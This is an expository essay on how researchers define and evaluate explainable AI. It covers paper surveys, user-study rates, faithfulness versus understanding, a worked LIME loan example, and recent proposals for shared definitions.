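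A stricter definition, which requires an explanation to be causal, would rule out attention without any experiment. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a claim by Grimsley and colleagues that attention can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can change the attention in a deep network while keeping everything else the same. The paper also warns against generalising from text classification, where random attention weights make little difference, to translation, where a model gets much worse without its learned weights.

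Researchers still use attention in this way. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the most heavily weighted sentences in a legal case as an explanation of the model's prediction. It repeats the argument that an explanation needn't be the only one, and tests the sentences by removing them to see whether the prediction changes. This test can show that the sentences mattered to the model, but a lawyer would still have to work out how they led to the predicted statute, so by Doran's definition the system is only comprehensible.

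## Which definitions do researchers follow, and would a shared one help?

Machine learning researchers often test whether explanations are faithful, but they seldom test whether people understand them. Moshkovitz and colleagues found this pattern in 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The papers come from the 2023 and 2024 conferences and ICLR 2025.

To find them, they searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out the papers that were mainly about explainability and answered 20 true-or-false questions about what each one claimed. These are some of the results:

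| What the paper claimed to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Propose a new way to measure explanations | 17% |
| Define explainability or interpretability mathematically | 11% |
| Run a user study | 11% |
| Simulate a user study | 4% |

About 20 per cent of the papers emphasised theory, but the theory usually dealt with side issues and not with what an explanation is.

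Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the more than 12,000 answers the language model gave and agreed with 22 (88 per cent). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere between 70 and 96 per cent. Errors matter most for the rarer claims. If the model wrongly reported a user study in just 5 per cent of the papers that had none, nearly half of the reported 11 per cent would be mistakes. But errors on this scale are too small to explain the gap between 56 and 11 per cent.

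The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In smaller samples of 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a language processing conference, 19 and 20 per cent claimed to include a user study. Mathematical definitions were even rarer in these samples, at zero and 4 per cent.

### Counting studies with people

A much larger count produced a far lower figure. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also used terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 reported some kind of human study, which is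 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

This figure is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. The search looked for "human" or "user" followed closely by a word such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "interview", but the list didn't include "study". It would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", which is probably the most common name for this kind of research. It would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7 per cent.

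They also cite three smaller counts, which covered papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI (Miller and colleagues), papers on systems that learn by trial and error (Wells and Bednarz), and papers from leading AI conferences (Nauta and colleagues).

| Count | Papers | Papers that tested explanations with people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 | None |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | 8 |
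| Nauta and colleagues | 300 | About 1 in 5 |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | At least 128 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | About 1 in 9 |

These counts cover different fields and years, so they can't be combined into a single rate. In each count, though, most papers included no test with people.

Some of the tests were weak. Of the 128 papers in the Scopus count, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Many recruited students to judge explanations meant for pilots or doctors, and many just asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable. Others compared the new explanation with an obviously worse one, such as a text full of grammatical errors.

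In 109 of the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts suggested an evaluation with people, nobody tested the explanations on anyone. Some of these papers only compared a system's output with labels that people had written earlier. Others claimed that their system was explainable by design and so didn't need an experiment.

### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, asking each about a recent project. Twenty wanted to enhance trust, but only four of the 34 ran a user study, so at least 16 aimed to increase trust without running a user study to check whether they had. The survey asked about "enhancing trust" rather than appropriate trust, so it is unclear how many shared DARPA's goal.

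Fifteen people checked whether explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, which was the most common method. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Twelve used a quantitative measure. Eight didn't check, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because the explanations matched their expectations.

Most respondents (26) still said the methods had helped significantly or moderately, although 15 said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. The Social Security experiment is another reason to doubt the positive answers, since its participants were just as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones.

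Eleven of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* said their current methods were not sufficient for their goals. All 15 used methods that alter a text, for example by removing words, and measure how the model's output changes. They wanted explanations that were faithful and easy to understand, but some found that explanations they understood could still be unclear to their clients.

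### The definition in use

These habits suggest that many machine learning researchers promise explanations that meet Gunning's definition but test them by Jacovi and Goldberg's criteria. The promise is clearest in research that involves users. Zhang and colleagues collected definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI" from 100 articles with user studies, and found that the definitions of all three terms frequently used the words "user", "understand", "system", "decision" and "model". "Faithful" isn't among the frequent words they list.

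But a researcher's choice of test doesn't prove what she thinks an explanation is. A faithfulness test can run overnight on a computer, while a user study takes money, time and participants. She may think understanding matters more and still test faithfulness because she lacks the resources for a user study. Some researchers also don't claim to help users. About 19 per cent of the conference papers were mainly about a network's internal mechanisms, and many researchers in that area want to learn how networks work rather than help a loan officer. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such research from their criticism.

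None of these counts recorded whether systems produce a finished line of reasoning, so they can't show how many researchers follow Doran and colleagues. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a study by Hoffman that offers a hint. Hoffman sorted the explanations from 34 systems into seven categories, including surface features, the AI's reasoning, and explanations that adapt as the user interacts with them. Most systems gave the kinds of explanation that do less to help people make sense of the AI.

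### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim made an early attempt to classify such tests, distinguishing three levels by how closely people are involved. The loan examples are invented.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing a real task | Loan officers use the explanations to review real applications |
| Human-grounded | Laypeople doing a simpler task | Volunteers predict the bank's decisions on made-up applications |
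| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program changes the facts that an explanation mentions and checks whether the decision changes |

Tests lower in the table are cheaper but show less about whether an explanation helps the people it is for. The randomisation test for saliency maps is functionally-grounded, and the Social Security experiment was roughly human-grounded.

Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers treat these levels as separate activities, so a developer may spend months improving an automatic score without finding out whether a better score helps anyone. They propose checking automatic scores against people's performance on a particular task before relying on them. For instance, a bank might score explanations by how short they are. If its loan officers made no better decisions with shorter explanations, the bank should stop using that score for explanations meant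 for them, though the score might still suit a message on an applicant's phone.

This is good advice for anyone who accepts Gunning's definition. But someone who thinks an explanation mainly has to be faithful has no reason to consider a test without people inferior. People can't tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, so a bigger user study wouldn't settle the question. Researchers can use the three levels to classify tests, but they still have to decide which property to test for.

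### The case for one definition

The main argument for a shared definition is that it would let researchers compare and build on each other's results. At present, two methods can give different explanations of the same decision, and nobody can say which is better because the methods address slightly different questions.

This happens with LIME, a popular post-hoc method. LIME creates altered versions of a case, runs the AI model on each one, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The user has to choose how far the altered cases may differ from the original. Moshkovitz and colleagues object that it is unclear what this choice is supposed to control.

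Suppose someone applies a simplified version of LIME to the refused loan, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. These are the weights it would find with a narrow choice and a wide one:

| Feature | Applicant's case and the four that differ from it in one feature | All 16 possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0 | 0.375 |
| Steady job | 0 | 0.375 |
| No arrears | 1 | 0.375 |
| Postcode on the favoured list | 1 | 0.375 |

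With the narrow choice, only arrears and postcode matter. With the wide one, all four features matter equally, because the bank in effect approves anyone who has at least three of the four. Both columns are correct. The first shows what would have changed this applicant's result, and the second shows what affects the bank's decisions in general. But if one paper reports the first and another the second, and both call it "feature importance", a reader will think the papers disagree.

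In the survey of 34 people, nine said it was unclear how to set a method's parameters, and eight hadn't known which method to choose. Between them they had used 40 different methods.

Shared words would help too, especially for "completeness", which researchers use in different senses. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) uses it for how accurately a description captures a model's behaviour. Moshkovitz and colleagues use it for whether an explanation covers enough for its intended use, while Barez and colleagues require a complete chain of thought to include every critical cause of the answer. If the bank tells the applicant that clearing her arrears would have got her the loan, the explanation may be complete in the second sense, because that is all she needs to know to reapply. But it is incomplete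 in the third sense, because it leaves out her postcode, which was also a critical cause of the decision.

A shared definition would also help auditors. Leue and colleagues see a uniform set of terms as a step towards certifying explainable systems, since an inspector can't certify an undefined property.

### The case for several

The case for several definitions is that people use explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose well may fail at another. Even a mathematically exact definition doesn't remove this problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise research on counterfactuals because it has a precise aim, which for the loan is to:

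minimise d(x, x′) subject to κ(x′) = approve

Here x is the applicant's real case, x′ is an altered one, κ is the model, and d measures how different the two cases are. If d counts the facts that change, clearing her arrears and moving to a listed postcode are equally large changes, because each alters one fact. The applicant would want a d that treats moving house as a much bigger change than paying off a debt. An auditor looking for discrimination would learn more from the postcode. Both can use the same formula, but they need different versions of d, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

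A single standard could also go wrong by following current research practice. If a committee based its definition on what machine learning researchers usually test, it would choose faithfulness. A bank could then meet the standard with a faithful explanation that its applicants didn't understand.

Most interviewees in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* thought common definitions were important, and some proposed explanations tailored to each kind of user. Both are possible if researchers agree on what the words mean and then say which standard a particular explanation has to meet. That much agreement is enough for the LIME example. The two papers would no longer appear to contradict each other if each stated its question, even if researchers never agreed on which question was more important.

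Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers to state what they are explaining and to whom. They don't recommend a universal benchmark for tests with people, because tasks and users vary too much. The case for requiring these statements is much stronger than the case for a single test that every explanation must pass.

### Three proposals from 2026

Leue and colleagues derived their definition of an explanation from three earlier ones in software engineering. Their definition, slightly simplified, is a piece of information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal.

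Under an earlier definition by Köhl and colleagues, an explanation had to make any representative of the group understand. Leue and colleagues think one piece of information rarely does this, because explaining usually involves several exchanges. The bank might tell the applicant about her arrears, she might ask whether anything else counted against her, and the bank might then mention her postcode. Under the new definition, an explanation only has to contribute to understanding, so each of the bank's replies can be one.

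This is more realistic, but it makes the definition easier to satisfy. A hint that helps only a little still contributes to understanding, and the definition sets no minimum. It also leaves open who chooses the goal. Leue and colleagues suggest goals such as customer satisfaction and trust for their example of a smart coffee machine, and a company could pursue those while telling people very little.

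Zhong's Interpret/Explain Schema separates two activities that other definitions often combine. An analyst first interprets information about a system, then gives someone else an account of it. The recipient has to interpret that account too, and may take it to mean something the analyst didn't intend. Interpretability is therefore how far an observer can get a meaningful understanding from a model or an explanation. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable.

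Zhong turns this into a framework for recording where each claim in an explanation came from. For the advice to clear her arrears, the record might look like this:

1. The analyst notes that "arrears" means overdue payments, and that the applicant can pay them off.
2. A program searches for changes that might lead to an approval.
3. The analyst submits the application without the arrears and records that the model approves it.
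4. The bank writes a letter that tells her this, and links the claim to the earlier records.

Each record also lists the claim's assumptions and limitations. If nobody had established that she could pay off the debt, the framework would mark that gap in the advice as unresolved. Whoever writes the letter may select and reword claims from the records but may not add new ones. This would expose a letter like the one about lending policy, whose writer had never seen the points table.

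The framework would help an auditor trace a mistake, but Zhong says fitting an explanation into it doesn't show that the explanation is correct, faithful, understood or useful. The definition of explainability requires only the *intention* to make something understandable, so an account can qualify even if no reader understands it. Zhong also classified the example methods without testing whether other people would classify them the same way.

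The proposal from Moshkovitz and colleagues is a checklist for research papers. Slightly reworded, it asks:

- Does the paper define precisely what it is trying to achieve?
- Could an experiment show that its main claim is false?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its aim?
- Does it describe a real use?
- Does it test the explanations with people in that setting?

A researcher could give almost any of the competing definitions as her first answer on the checklist, and reviewers could then hold her to it. The checklist would make it harder for researchers to promise understanding but test only faithfulness. But it doesn't define an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues call a formal definition the "holy grail" and list it as an open problem. They also don't say how well an explanation must do in these tests, and they accept that no single paper may meet all five requirements.

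### Should methods come first?

Some researchers may think it is too early for any of this. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss three versions of the objection.

One objection to seeking theoretical foundations is that many current methods are broken or misleading, so a theory built on them would waste effort, and researchers should discard those methods and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that foundations can be clear goals and tests, which would also apply to new methods, and don't have to be theorems about existing ones. This reply is convincing, because without a test nobody can tell which methods to discard.

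Another argument is that new methods can help people now, while foundations may take years. The authors think this is short-sighted, since shared principles could save more work later than small improvements would. That may be true, but they can't show it yet, and most of the people they surveyed said existing methods had helped them.

The most serious argument for developing methods before agreeing on a definition comes from the history of deep learning. Engineers found network designs that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. Explainability might develop in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because anyone could check whether a new network made fewer mistakes on the same set of images. They say explainability has no such measure, so new methods are more likely to add to the confusion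 than to resolve it.

This reply is right about the difference, but it also weakens the case for starting with definitions. Deep learning researchers agreed on a test for image recognition without ever agreeing on what it means to recognise an image. A widely accepted test for explainability, such as whether auditors can find a hidden bias in a model, might help the field more than another definition. Someone would still have to decide that finding bias was worth measuring, but that is much easier to agree on than what an explanation is.

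New methods can also lead to better tests. Adebayo and colleagues could not have shown that some saliency maps did not depend on the model if other researchers had not already invented the maps. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite that experiment as a good example of a claim that could have failed. They object to the balance of research, in which 77 per cent of papers propose a method and 11 per cent state formally what such a method should achieve, but they don't ask anyone to stop developing methods.

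*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* offers a provisional glossary for its own use instead of proposing universal definitions, and argues that further attempts to reform the field might make the confusion worse. For complex models, it proposes replacing post-hoc explanations meant to build users' trust with other work, including protocols for experts to verify a system's outputs.

Verification would often be a better basis for trust than an explanation that might be false. A doctor may care more that a diagnostic system has proved reliable on patients like hers than about which pixels it used. But verification wouldn't much help an applicant who was refused a loan. Experts could confirm that the bank's model predicts repayment accurately, and she still wouldn't know that her postcode had counted against her.
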